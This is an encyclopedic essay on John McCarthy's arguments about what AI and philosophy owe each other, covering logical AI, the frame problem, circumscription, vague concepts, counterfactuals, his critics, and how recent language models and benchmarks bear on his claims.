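# John McCarthy on what AI and philosophy owe each other

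## The two essays and the case for an exchange

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American computer scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence (AI). He helped organise the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and he chose the field's name. The name was deliberately bold. In *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1989) explained that he wanted it to make people compare their current projects with the long-term goal. In 1958 he began work on Lisp, which became the standard programming language of AI research, and he spent most of his career at Stanford University.

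That goal was human-level AI, a machine that can handle the range of problems people handle. McCarthy believed that nobody could build one without taking sides on questions philosophers regard as theirs, such as what knowledge is. He also believed that philosophers would gain from the attempt, because anyone who tries to build a thing with beliefs soon finds out how little the usual theories of belief specify. His interest went back at least to *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969). A draft, *AI and philosophy for Daedalus paper* (McCarthy, 1987), attributes part of the overlap to the fact that philosophy, though it had long ago given up psychology and the other sciences, still claimed jurisdiction over questions that AI had to answer.

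McCarthy set out the view in full in two essays. The first, *What Has AI in Common with Philosophy?* (McCarthy, 1995), ran to four pages in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It directly followed a companion paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman, and the two papers introduced a joint session at the conference. A web version dated 29 February 1996 (McCarthy, 1996) listed nine philosophical attitudes that McCarthy thought intelligent programs required. The second essay, *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (McCarthy, 2006), a draft dated 13 April 2006, expanded the list to seventeen philosophical presuppositions and five scientific ones.

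He wrote the longer essay for *Philosophy of information* (2008), the eighth volume of a handbook of the philosophy of science. The project's web page, *Handbook on the Philosophy of Information* (van Benthem and Adriaans 2007), listed the chapter under another title, "Information in Artificial Intelligence". In their *Introduction*, the volume's editors, Adriaans and van Benthem, describe a chapter on representation, context and common sense reasoning that poses challenges to philosophers, which fits the April 2006 draft well. The abstract on McCarthy's Stanford web page differs from the draft's in one respect. It opens with the claim, absent from the draft, that AI has closer scientific connections with philosophy than other sciences have.

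### Logical AI and the designer stance

McCarthy had in mind machines built on logical AI, his own approach, in which a program stores what it knows as sentences of logic and decides what to do by inference. In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated how such a program would run. Suppose a robot's sensors deliver a new sentence, "The edge of a cliff is near." The program fetches its stored sentences about cliffs, gravity, damage and the effects of braking, deduces that it ought to halt, and halts. Dennett noted that the hard part is completing these steps in time.

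McCarthy argued for using logic on the grounds that a fact in a sentence is more flexible than the same fact in program code, because the person who supplies it need not know how the program works or what it will use the fact for. In 1958 he proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve just by telling it things. Three decades later he admitted that it was still far from realisable. In 2006 he granted that the other main approach, imitating the human nervous system, "may also work".

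The exchange with philosophy depends less on logic than on what McCarthy called the designer stance. While philosophers ask what belief is, a designer asks what kind of belief a machine needs to behave intelligently and how to build it in. McCarthy applied this stance to language in his working notes. In *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, McCarthy (1990) imagined a surgeon and a nurse who have worked together so often that they hardly need to speak. Now and then the nurse cannot tell which instrument comes next, and the surgeon says "scalpel". McCarthy started from the job the word does, which is to change the nurse's state of mind, and treated the single word as basic rather than as shorthand for a full English sentence. The designer then decides which mental states would be useful and looks for data structures that could realise them in a machine.

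Dennett had already used the phrase "design stance" differently, for a way of understanding existing things by their purpose. A traveller who sets a motel alarm clock expects it to ring because that is what alarm clocks are for, without asking whether a quartz crystal or a balance wheel keeps the time. Organisms can be explained in the same way. McCarthy's designer, however, has no clock yet and must work out how to make one. This difference matters because a theory of belief might explain people perfectly well without helping anyone build a machine. In 1996 McCarthy thanked Sloman for pointing out that he had misapplied Dennett's label to the clock, and renamed that attitude the functional stance. By 2006 he was again describing the design stance in terms of what a thing is designed to do.

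### Why a machine would need philosophy

McCarthy argues that a human-level machine would act independently and learn from experience, so it would collect facts of every kind and need a general view of the world to organise them. That view cannot be neutral, because a program that learns must already treat some inputs as grounds for belief and ignore others, which amounts to a position on what knowledge is and how an agent gets it.

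McCarthy's best support for this step is the damage he thought logical positivism did to AI. The movement tied meaning to observation, which tempted AI researchers to describe the world only as relations between a program's movements and the sensor readings that followed. A robot built that way could learn that turning its camera left brings back a red patch, but it could not represent the fact that a ball is lying behind the sofa. McCarthy rated its abilities below those of a two-week-old baby. He had made a similar mistake himself. Around 1950 he modelled the brain as an automaton coupled to an environment drawn from a range of possible environments, and measured learning by the fall in entropy, or uncertainty, about which environment it was. He gave the idea up because he could not see how to state any specific fact about our own world in it. In both cases, a decision about the form of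 knowledge, made before anyone wrote any code, fixed what the machine could know.

McCarthy did not think AI researchers could simply borrow a finished theory from philosophers. He wrote that no philosophical system in the areas he cared about was well enough defined to serve as the basis of a usable program. In the 1989 lecture he went further about belief, saying that there were not even any candidates for a theory as precise as a computer requires. He concluded that AI must get by with limited and approximate concepts, and added that perhaps people have nothing better.

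McCarthy conceded that most AI programs need no philosophy. Their designers do the philosophy in advance and build a restricted picture of the world into the program. Chess was his standard example. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not represent the fact that it was a chess program, or that it examined far more irrelevant moves than a person would. The driverless vehicles in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race run by an American defence research agency, had no information about their 20 or so rivals, because the referees paused them before they could meet. The designers saw no need to include such facts. But the concession also makes his thesis hard to refute, because a defender can always attribute a program's success without philosophy to the narrowness of its task.

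Language models, the AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and underlie most leading systems in 2026, remove that defence. A single model can converse, write software and do mathematics, though nobody wrote a theory of knowledge into it. Its basic training consists of predicting the next piece of a text, a kind of prediction McCarthy had considered and rejected. In his notes McCarthy (1980) listed "sequence extrapolation" among the blind alleys of AI, and in the 1989 lecture he judged that experiments in sequence prediction had produced only obvious results. So the step from "the machine needs a general view of the world" to "its designers must build one in" looks wrong. McCarthy was less rigid about this step than his programme suggests. In 2006 he thought that a machine could learn from sense data what evolution has taught babies about physical objects, though he expected this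 to be "quite hard". The earlier steps of the argument hold up better. A language model that can discuss evidence and weigh testimony has some working treatment of knowledge, which it picked up from human writing, although its makers cannot read that treatment directly as they could an axiom.

### What philosophers get in return

In *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI*, which covers two books by Dennett, McCarthy (1988) acknowledged that philosophers had worked for more than 2,000 years on questions they shared with AI. He hoped to persuade some of them to take up the old topics more concretely, in notations definite enough for AI to use later. In return, AI could offer its experience of building small versions of big concepts. A small version has to run, and when it fails, it tends to fail at a point that the abstract discussion had skipped.

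The frame problem is the standard case. McCarthy and Hayes reasoned about action in a notation called the situation calculus, in which Result(a, s) stands for the situation that comes about when an agent performs action a in situation s. Two rules describe moving and painting a toy block b, on condition that the action succeeds:

Location(b, Result(Move(b, l), s)) = l

Color(b, Result(Paint(b, c), s)) = c

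By the first rule, a block that a robot moves to place l is then at l. By the second, a block that it paints colour c then has colour c. Now take a red block, move it across the table and ask what colour it is. Any child knows the answer, but the program cannot derive it, because the rule for moving concerns location only and nothing connects the colour after the move with the colour before it. Someone has to add a further rule:

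Color(b, Result(Move(b, l), s)) = Color(b, s)

Painting a block likewise needs a rule that the block stays where it was. With 10 actions and 20 properties there are 200 action-property pairs, and since most actions leave most properties unchanged, the programmer may have to write close to 200 such rules. The frame problem is how to avoid writing them all out.

An obvious remedy is to let the program assume that things stay as they are unless it has reason to think otherwise. That requires nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a reasoner may withdraw conclusions when new facts come in. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who had grown discouraged about logic, posed a challenge that shows why this is difficult. Somebody loads a gun, waits, then fires it at a man called Fred. The program should conclude that Fred dies. But if it is told only to keep unexpected changes to a minimum, it can accept either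 of two outcomes. In one, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. In the other, the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred is fine. Each outcome avoids a change that the other requires, so the instruction gives no basis for choosing between them.

Vladimir Lifschitz, another logician of AI, got the right answer by having the program minimise causes and not changes. No rule makes waiting a cause of unloading, so the second story drops out. One general axiom then covers every non-effect at once:

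¬affects(a, f, s) ⊃ (holds(f, result(a, s)) ≡ holds(f, s))

If action a does not affect property f in situation s, then f holds after the action if and only if it held before. McCarthy accepted this as a solution to the puzzle, but he was not sure that anybody could write down a large body of common sense in the same style without further unpleasant surprises.

Dennett thought the frame problem was AI's best contribution to philosophy, a deep problem about knowledge that generations of philosophers had ignored. Plato came near it in the *Theaetetus*, where he compared knowledge to birds in an aviary. A man may own them all and still not have the one he wants in his hand. Dennett argued that retrieving the right knowledge at the right moment is far harder than Plato supposed. His problem is wider than McCarthy's. The 200 non-effects are a problem only for people who write down the effects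 of actions in logic, and language models contain no such list. Any agent that knows more than it has time to consult faces Dennett's problem, however it stores what it knows, so the wider form is the one that deserves a place in philosophy, if either does.

McCarthy also gave philosophers a list of problems to work on. In the 1996 version, he asks which statements about belief, causal statements and counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened if something had been different) are useful. He also asks how an event relates to the smaller events that make it up. For example, if a man is asked how he went to Boston and replies that he drove to the airport, parked and took a flight, what makes that an answer to "how"? Another problem is when a reply is responsive. "Vladimir's wife's husband's telephone number" correctly describes Vladimir's number but doesn't help someone who wants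 to know it. In the 2006 draft he added, among other things, the question of how a term in a robot's memory refers to a thing in the world. He had changed his mind about this question, since in a letter to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, McCarthy (1979) had doubted that there was any real problem about reference, while allowing that this might reflect his philosophical inexperience.

These are good questions, and the word "useful" makes them unusual, because answering them requires a selection rather than a definition. Language models now handle the Vladimir case easily, and no philosopher had to supply the criterion first. A stated criterion would still be worth having, for instance to check whether a system's answers are responsive. But it would be an analysis of what an existing machine does, whereas McCarthy wanted the criterion before the machine was built.

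### Theories that rule out human-level AI

McCarthy attached a condition to the exchange and worded it in two ways. In the abstract of the 2006 draft, he says that philosophical theories are useful to AI only if they do not preclude human-level artificial systems. This is hard to object to, since an engineer trying to build a flying machine has little use for a theory on which flight is impossible. In the introduction, he makes the far stronger claim that such theories "can make sense" only on that condition, which turns a working assumption into a test of whether a theory is coherent.

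The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle opposed McCarthy's view. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus attacked the assumptions that rules can capture all human knowledge and that the world divides into separate facts for a program to store. He held that intelligent behaviour depends on having a body, on human needs and on a grasp of situations that does not come from following rules. Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. McCarthy classed Dreyfus among those who hold AI impossible and Searle among those who call it a contradiction in terms, and declared that the methodological basis of such arguments "has to be wrong". He offered little support for this and admitted that the passage was somewhat dogmatic. Whether a machine can reach human level is the point in dispute, so the strong version of his argument begs the question by ruling out a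 negative answer instead of refuting it. McCarthy's reply looks like one of the philosophically naive rebuttals that Sloman, in his companion paper, warned AI's defenders to avoid.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, gave a better reply to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He pointed out that the philosophers Dreyfus relied on had exposed the weakness of certain crude models of behaviour, but that this would count against robots only if computers had to conform to those models, which they don't. The record up to 2026 supports Papert. Language models do a great deal that was supposed to need a body and a human upbringing, so Dreyfus's book has failed as a forecast of what computers can't do. His criticism of explicit rules has held up better, and it applies to McCarthy, because the systems that succeeded learn instead of relying on a stock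 of hand-written facts about the world.

Searle's case is different because he could grant that a machine answers every question as well as a person and still deny that it understands any of them. His theory passes McCarthy's test if "human-level" means human-level performance, since it does not preclude that. If the term means having a mind like ours, the test assumes what Searle denies, and benchmark scores cannot settle whether he is right.

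### How philosophers received the offer

Sloman argued in *A Philosophical Encounter* (1995) that philosophy needs AI to make progress on the nature of mind, and that AI needs philosophy to clarify its goals, methods and concepts. He also observed that most AI researchers regarded philosophy as irrelevant to their work. Clark Glymour went further in *Artificial intelligence is philosophy* (1988), describing AI as philosophical explication turned into computer programs.

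The sharpest dispute had come earlier, in the winter 1988 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, Hilary Putnam asked whether AI had taught us anything important about the mind, and was inclined to say it had not. He regarded AI as a branch of engineering whose practitioners habitually oversold it. He recalled a symposium where a famous AI researcher had boasted of machines that understood children's stories. Putnam pointed out that someone had to revise the program for each new story.

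Putnam's deeper complaint concerned background knowledge. As far as anyone knows, nobody who has entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. We should not infer that an Inuit speaker who walks in will lose the language, but explaining why requires other knowledge, and no theory of induction explained how a machine would acquire it. Researchers could write it all in by hand, which Putnam thought would take generations and produce something dreadfully unimaginative, or they could build a device that learned it from people, as a child does. He thought only the second project deserved the name of artificial intelligence, and he saw nobody with an interesting idea of how a general learning strategy might work. In his view, *Daedalus* should have waited for such an idea before publishing an issue on AI.

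Dennett, replying in the same issue, found it odd to blame AI for failing in a quarter of a century at problems that philosophy had failed at for two millennia. He argued that AI also contributes new problems and discipline. Philosophers are hardly ever surprised by their own thought experiments, he said, while AI researchers are surprised all the time because their programs have to run. He accused Putnam of ruling out in advance what only building and testing could decide. Putnam denied in an endnote that he had offered any such proof, and he was right, since he allows in his paper that the optimists may be correct about learning. Dennett supported the exchange without endorsing McCarthy's logic. He treated the logicists as one faction among several and thought the mind more likely to be a gadget, full of shortcuts and improvised repairs.

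Language models come close to the device Putnam asked for. They acquire background knowledge from human language by a general procedure, though they learn it from text rather than by growing up in a community. AI now deserves its issue of *Daedalus* by Putnam's own standard. His original question is still harder to answer, because a machine may learn what people know without learning it the way people do.

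Few philosophers took up McCarthy's offer. Richmond Thomason edited a volume in 1989 to acquaint philosophers with logical AI, but in *Remarks on "Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense"* he reported that they were still ignoring the work. Floridi (2002) credited McCarthy, Sloman and others with seeing that computing would change philosophy, but thought they had mistaken the nature of the change. The philosophy of AI that McCarthy predicted in 1995 is now an academic subject, and it has turned towards systems that learn. One current view in the field is that the limits of machine learning are looser than people long supposed, because more data can bring sudden improvement, and that its characteristic faults, such as trouble reasoning about causes, may be quite close to those of human reasoning.

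## Knowledge, common sense and inexact concepts

### A world outside the machine

McCarthy's list of presuppositions begins with realism, the view that the world exists whether or not anyone knows about it. Intelligent Martians and robots would need the same facts of physics and mathematics as people do. Since humans evolved in a world that once had no humans, McCarthy found it odd to regard the world as something people construct out of their sensations, and odder still to program a robot to see it as the robot's own construct.

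Realism gives the designer a standard for judging whether a robot's beliefs are wrong. On the correspondence theory of truth, which McCarthy adopted, a belief is true when it matches the facts. If a robot policeman believes a car is doing 20 mph when it is doing 75, the designer needs to debug it by changing how it gathers information. McCarthy wanted a similar standard for reference, the link between a term and the thing it stands for. If somebody asks a robot for block B3 and it picks up only that block, its term refers correctly. He offered little beyond such simple cases and admitted that he was not sure what cognitive scientists meant by the "symbol grounding problem".

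A robot must also distinguish appearance from reality. A chess program that receives typed moves can ignore the difference, but a robot that looks at a wooden board has to work out which piece stands on which square from a camera image of carved shapes seen at some angle. It will sometimes get this wrong, so it should not always believe what it sees.

Logical positivism fails as a design principle because it leaves out the reality behind appearances. The robot with the red patches records only appearances, so its record has no place for the lasting ball that explains them. In 1914 Bertrand Russell proposed constructing science out of sensation. McCarthy thought it had long been more feasible to do the reverse and use science to explain sensation.

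He also objected to positivism's suspicion of concepts that nobody can yet test. McCarthy (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, used the example of Molière's comic doctor, who explains that a sleeping powder works because it contains a "dormitive virtue". The doctor is foolish to present this as certain. But if he suspected that all substances that make people sleepy share an ingredient, and that he could extract it by shaking the powder in ether and water, he would have a fragment of a scientific theory. Even if he had no idea how to test it, the conjecture would be worth passing on to someone more scientific. A machine that rejected untestable concepts on principle would discard it.

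An agent that believes in an objective world still needs a notation for describing it. The most complete description of a gas would give the position and velocity of every molecule, but no robot can observe these, and no computer could store them or use them for prediction. McCarthy and Hayes therefore asked for epistemological adequacy, meaning that a notation must be able to express the partial information an agent really has. For example, a person outdoors knows that the wind is strong and gusty. *A Lot of Concepts*, part of McCarthy's survey of logical AI, notes that the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern the flow of air, give no practical way to write that down. Knowledge of people is partial too. A three-year-old knows that a store clerk will take money for goods and will object if a customer walks out without paying, but does not know what an employee is. An adequate notation must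 be able to express only what the child knows.

### Concepts without exact edges

Much of this partial knowledge uses concepts that nobody can define exactly. A child who knows lemons as small yellow fruit can find them in a shop, but "small yellow fruit" is not a definition. McCarthy observed that geneticists could breed large blue lemons, and that there might be good reasons to call them lemons. Philosophers call such a class a natural kind, meaning that its members share more properties than anyone has discovered. The child's rough concept works because there is no continuous range of fruits between lemons and oranges. It can even be exact in a limited setting. McCarthy pointed out in *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* that, in a particular grocery, a thing may be a lemon if and only if it is a small yellow fruit.

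People can improve their concept of a lemon by learning more about lemons. Mount Everest is different. Nobody can say of every rock whether it belongs to the mountain, and McCarthy denied that there is a hidden truth about it. Two geographers working separately would not arrive at the same boundary, and would have to settle on one together. Yet it is definite that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed Everest in 1953. There is also a truth, which somebody may one day discover, about whether George Mallory and Andrew Irvine reached the summit in 1924. So a program can store the sentence

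Climbed(Everest, 1953, {Hillary, Tenzing})

and reason from it without any definition of Everest. McCarthy suggested describing such concepts by some conditions that are necessary and others that are sufficient, and leaving the gap between them open.

The philosopher Achille Varzi argued in *Vagueness in Geography* (2001) that the vagueness is in the name "Everest" rather than in the mountain. There are many candidates for Everest, each with a precise boundary, and the name doesn't specify which one we mean. The sentence saying that Hillary and Tenzing climbed Everest in 1953 is also true on this view, because they stood on top of every plausible candidate. A designer therefore does not need to settle this dispute, but does need a general account of when it is safe to reason with an inexact concept, which McCarthy never supplied. He noted that the concept of a person's wealth makes sense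 today but not over a period of 10,000 years. A program given only sentences about wealth cannot determine at what point between the two the concept becomes unreliable.

McCarthy also thought philosophers allowed too few kinds of things to exist. He agreed with the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine that a theory is committed to the existence of whatever its variables range over, but he wanted the variables to range over much more than many philosophers liked. For example, a boat with a leak and no oars has two things wrong with it. A program that counts or repairs them needs to include "things wrong with the boat" among its objects, and to treat the leak and the water rushing in as one fault.

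His example of Kepler shows why concepts belong on the list too. Ordinary logic lets a reasoner replace a term with any other term for the same thing. When McCarthy wrote, astronomers counted nine planets, so "nine" and "the number of planets" stood for the same number. Kepler knew that nine is composite, a product of smaller whole numbers. Substitution would imply that he also knew that the number of planets is composite, but he did not know this, since he had never heard of Uranus, Neptune or Pluto.

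McCarthy (1979), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, blocked the substitution by treating concepts as objects separate from the things they are concepts of. In the notation of the 2006 draft, a doubled first letter marks a concept:

¬Knew(Kepler, CComposite(NNumber(PPlanets)))

Knew(Kepler, CComposite(CConcept1(Number(Planets))))

The first line denies Kepler a piece of knowledge that involves the concept "the number of planets". In the second, Number(Planets) is the number itself, nine, and CConcept1 turns that number into the standard concept of it. The two concepts are different objects even though they pick out the same number, so nobody can swap one for the other. (Kepler in fact counted six planets. Six is composite as well, so he would have been right by luck, which most philosophers would not call knowledge.)

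### Acting on incomplete facts

An agent with partial observations, partial theories and ill-defined concepts is in what McCarthy called the common sense informatic situation. He thought that understanding it was the biggest single problem for AI. It is so hard because there is no limit set in advance on which facts may matter. McCarthy describes a woman at a butcher's counter who remembers that her son likes steak and is flying in that afternoon. She decides to check whether his plane is on time, so she needs the airline's telephone number for flight information, which no description of shopping for dinner would have included.

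In a bounded informatic situation, by contrast, a person has already decided what to take into account. Astronomers who calculate orbits from Newton's law of gravitation usually leave out the solar wind. MYCIN, a 1970s program for advising physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, shows how such a boundary can exclude relevant information. According to *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984), the program's variables covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Doctors entered a patient's age and symptoms, but the program never compared one patient with another, so they could not enter the fact that the last patient with the same symptoms had died.

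Within the limits of its knowledge, MYCIN outscored medical students, interns and practising physicians, and matched experts in bacterial disease when they worked under the same conditions. But it could not detect those limits. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then. MYCIN's programmers could revise it, but people have to take in new kinds of fact by themselves. McCarthy concluded that a human-level machine must be able to do so too.

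A reasoner who cannot list everything relevant must still draw conclusions and be ready to withdraw them. Ordinary logic does not allow withdrawal, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when someone adds more. People, however, conclude that Tweety can fly when told that Tweety is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. In 1982, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used the flight of birds to argue that logic was unsuited to common sense, since anyone can keep thinking of exceptions. McCarthy took up the challenge in a draft, *A Bird Can Fly* (1982). The 1988 paper adds birds with their feet encased in concrete to the exceptions.

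His solution gathers all the exceptions, including those nobody has thought of, under one predicate, *ab*, for "abnormal":

(∀x)(bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) ⊃ flies(x))

For every x, if x is a bird and is not abnormal in aspect 2, then x flies. Aspect 2 is a label for the bird's ability to fly. Without this label, a bird that was abnormal because it could not fly would also count as abnormal in every other way.

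The rule does nothing by itself, because a program that knows only that Tweety is a bird cannot prove that Tweety is normal. The missing step is circumscription, McCarthy's method of assuming as few abnormal things as the facts permit. Let A(ab, flies) stand for everything in the program's store of facts. Circumscription replaces it with the stronger statement

A(ab, flies) ∧ (∀ab′ flies′)(A(ab′, flies′) ⊃ ¬(ab′ < ab))

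Here ab′ < ab means that the things abnormal under ab′ are only some of those abnormal under ab. So the facts hold, and no smaller selection of abnormal things would fit them. Suppose the program knows that Tweety and Pip are birds, that Pip is a penguin and that penguins are abnormal in aspect 2. These facts are consistent with only Pip being abnormal or with both birds being abnormal. Circumscription keeps the first option, so the program concludes that Tweety flies. If the program then learns that Tweety is also a penguin, the first option no longer fits the facts, and the program drops that conclusion.

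McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, extended this treatment to the frame problem, among others. The treatment is weak for the frame problem because, as the story of Fred and the gun showed, several minimal sets of abnormal things may fit the facts equally well.

A unique answer can also be wrong. In the 19th century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated how long a molten Earth would have taken to cool to its present temperature. He first got 98 million years and later reduced this to between 20 and 40 million, although geologists who counted layers of sediment already had larger figures. McCarthy considered the calculation correct and the reasoning nonmonotonic, because Kelvin had assumed that the only sources of energy were those he could infer from the science he knew. Then in 1896 Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity, which heats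 the Earth from inside. McCarthy's account left out an objection the engineer John Perry had made a year before that discovery, that heat might travel through the Earth's interior faster than Kelvin supposed. Geophysicists now think that this mattered more than radioactivity. Refining circumscription would not have prevented Kelvin's error, since nobody can make an exception for an unknown phenomenon. McCarthy accepted this, and thought that careful reasoning of this kind usually gives good results but never the certainty of mathematics.

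Probability was the obvious alternative to nonmonotonic logic for dealing with exceptions. In the 1988 paper McCarthy objected that nobody had worked out which probabilistic sentences a program should use, and he expected the logic to work better. Language models have since used probability instead. They calculate probabilities for the next piece of a text, and nobody had to write the sentences McCarthy was asking for.

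### What trained systems have learned

McCarthy made several claims specific enough to check. In 2006 he wrote that no AI system could learn facts expressed in ordinary language on web pages. He called the lack of common sense the main obstacle to human-level AI, and held that no amount of computer power would make up for it. *A Lot of Concepts* adds that to learn many important concepts a program "must have more than a set of weights" (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

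The first claim was true when he made it but is now long out of date. Language models learn facts in bulk from web pages and store them in weights. They score above 90% on popular tests of academic knowledge, so researchers built a harder one, Humanity's Last Exam, described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It has 2,500 expert-level questions, chosen after rejecting any that leading models could already answer. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7% right in early 2025. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, against about 90% for human experts in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Language models do share one of MYCIN's faults. Most of those tested in the benchmark paper gave wrong answers with high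 confidence, and their calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was above 70%.

Skill at textbook physics, like expert knowledge, is not common sense. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that leading models did well on every physics benchmark it examined. Experts reviewed answers marked as errors and traced 63% of the cases to faults in the benchmarks. But the problems were well posed and had definite answers, so someone had already decided which forces to consider. In McCarthy's terms, the models were working in a bounded situation, the kind in which MYCIN also did well.

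A more relevant test is to ask models to do things that almost anyone can do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 such prompts, for instance to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeated run of every variant in a family. Given four tries, however, they succeeded on every family. So the best models have these abilities but use them less dependably than people would expect from systems that can do advanced mathematics.

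The exam can show only a limited amount about common sense, for two reasons. Only 16 of the prompts test common sense about the physical world, such as gravity or the persistence of objects. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, so the exam collects known weak spots. Where the models went wrong is more informative, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. *StateSight* (2026), which tests whether models can reconstruct a spatial arrangement from images, also found that misreading or misreconstructing the image was the most common kind of error, ahead of faulty reasoning. The difficulty is largely in getting from appearance to reality, which McCarthy's chess robot has to do before it can think about a move.

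Whether these systems hold an internal picture of the world is harder to say, because most of the evidence comes from their answers. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial reasoning about scenes in which something moves. On questions about relations such as "closer to", OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time and people 87.2%. The comparison is rough, since people and models answered different subsets of the questions. But the model had no three-dimensional input and no geometry module, so it learned whatever it knows about space. People did much better when the movement left the answer unchanged (84%) than when it changed the answer (68.5%), as one would expect if they assume that things stay as they were.

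*CogGym* (2026) found evidence to the contrary. It compared models' judgments with people's in experiments from 100 published papers, using R², where 1 is a perfect match. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning, with an R² of .33 for images and .24 for video. A model can differ from people without being wrong, but the fit also varied greatly between experiments within a single paper. If the model has a picture of the physical world, it seems to differ from ours. Right answers also don't reveal the form of what a model has learned, which could be something like a map or a very large stock of rules of thumb.

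McCarthy linked three claims, and the success of neural networks affects each differently. It shows he was wrong that people would have to write much of a machine's view of the world into it by hand. It does not refute his claim that common sense can be expressed in logic, but it removes the main reason for thinking that a machine must store its common sense in that form. McCarthy allowed that imitating the brain "may also work", and that is the approach that succeeded, though today's networks imitate the brain only loosely.

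McCarthy's broader claim, that a capable machine needs a view of the world, has fared much better. A language model can discuss a ball that has rolled out of sight, withdraw a conclusion about Tweety, and use the name "Everest" without an exact boundary for the mountain. It learned to do so by predicting text, which looks like the positivist's programme of relating inputs to later inputs. But McCarthy objected to a machine that can represent only such relations, and a system trained on prediction may come to represent much more. The text also helps, because its writers already believed in lasting objects. A robot that started from raw camera images would not have this help, so the success of language models leaves open how hard it would be for the robot to learn that the ball is still behind the sofa.

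## Causality, free will and ethics

McCarthy held that a robot must reason about causes because it needs to know what its actions will bring about, but it does not have to wait for philosophers to agree on what a cause is. Suppose Susan throws a baseball through a school window. When the principal discusses her punishment, McCarthy observed, it is simply true that Susan's baseball broke the window. Blaming the building contractor for not putting a grille in front of the window would be outside the scope of that discussion. Everyday talk about causes is often right within a limited context like this one. A program that also had to advise the school on its next building would need to consider the missing grille, and McCarthy said that the relation between narrow and wider contexts still needed study.

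### The collision that did not happen

In the main example in the 2006 draft, a policeman stops a driver for overtaking a BMW near the top of a hill and tickets him for reckless driving. The policeman explains that if another car had been coming the other way, the two cars would have collided head-on. No car came, but the counterfactual supports the conclusion that the driver really was reckless, and it may make him more careful next time. People can also learn from benefits they missed. McCarthy (1990), in *Counterfactuals for the Practical Man*, mentions someone who would have avoided a useless trip by phoning to ask whether the restaurant was open on Monday.

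The driver cannot learn anything from the plain "if" of mathematical logic. Logicians count an "if" sentence as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. No car came over the hill, so "if a car came over the hill, there was a collision" is true. But "if a car came over the hill, everybody got home safely" is true for the same reason. A driver who believed both sentences would have no reason to change his habits.

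The policeman's counterfactual is useful even though it is vague. It would be odd for the driver to ask what kind of car the policeman had in mind. But he could sensibly object that he would have seen the other car's headlights reflected on a barn at the top of the hill. A program that understood the exchange would have to fit the barn into its reasoning, even though no one had mentioned a barn before then.

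### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

McCarthy wanted a way of deciding whether a counterfactual is true that a program could carry out. He set it out with numbers in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). Suppose a theory describes some part of the world by three quantities, x, y and z, and a fourth quantity depends on them:

u = f(x, y, z), where f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5

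At present x, y and z all equal 1, so u is 3. Within the theory, "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true because it means that u is 5 when we change x to 2 and leave y and z alone. McCarthy called such counterfactuals Cartesian, after the Cartesian product, the set of all combinations of values that the quantities can take. In this set, we can always change one value and keep the others.

Outside the theory, the sentence may not hold, because someone could argue that if x were 2, y would be 3, and then u need not be 5. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, gives an example of how easily this happens. You are standing on top of a high building with no safety net below. I say that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net and you would live. I changed whether you jumped but kept the net missing,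 while you changed both.

McCarthy answered that some theories deserve preference. In *A Cartesian Product Theory of Counterfactuals* (1983), he imagined two ski instructors who watch a student fall. One says that the student would have stayed up if he had bent his knees. The other says that he would still have fallen and should have put his weight on his downhill ski. They look at a videotape and agree that the first instructor was right. McCarthy thought they could agree because they share a theory of skiing, which treats the skier roughly as a jointed stick figure on a slope of a certain shape. The theory gives the outcome for each combination of movements without predicting which ones the student will make, so the instructors can imagine the knees bent and leave everything else as it was on the tape. The theory deserves preference because it fits the experience of generations of ski instructors.

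Philosophers more often use an account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970. On their account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in all the closest possible worlds where its first part holds. Lewis measured closeness by overall similarity to the actual world. McCarthy saw no way to program this. In his example, the student's knees might be stiff from a childhood accident that happened because a mosquito annoyed his father at the wheel. McCarthy wrote that the instructors would discuss the mosquito only after several beers. Without the accident, the student might have worried less, eaten more and fallen anyway because he was too fat.

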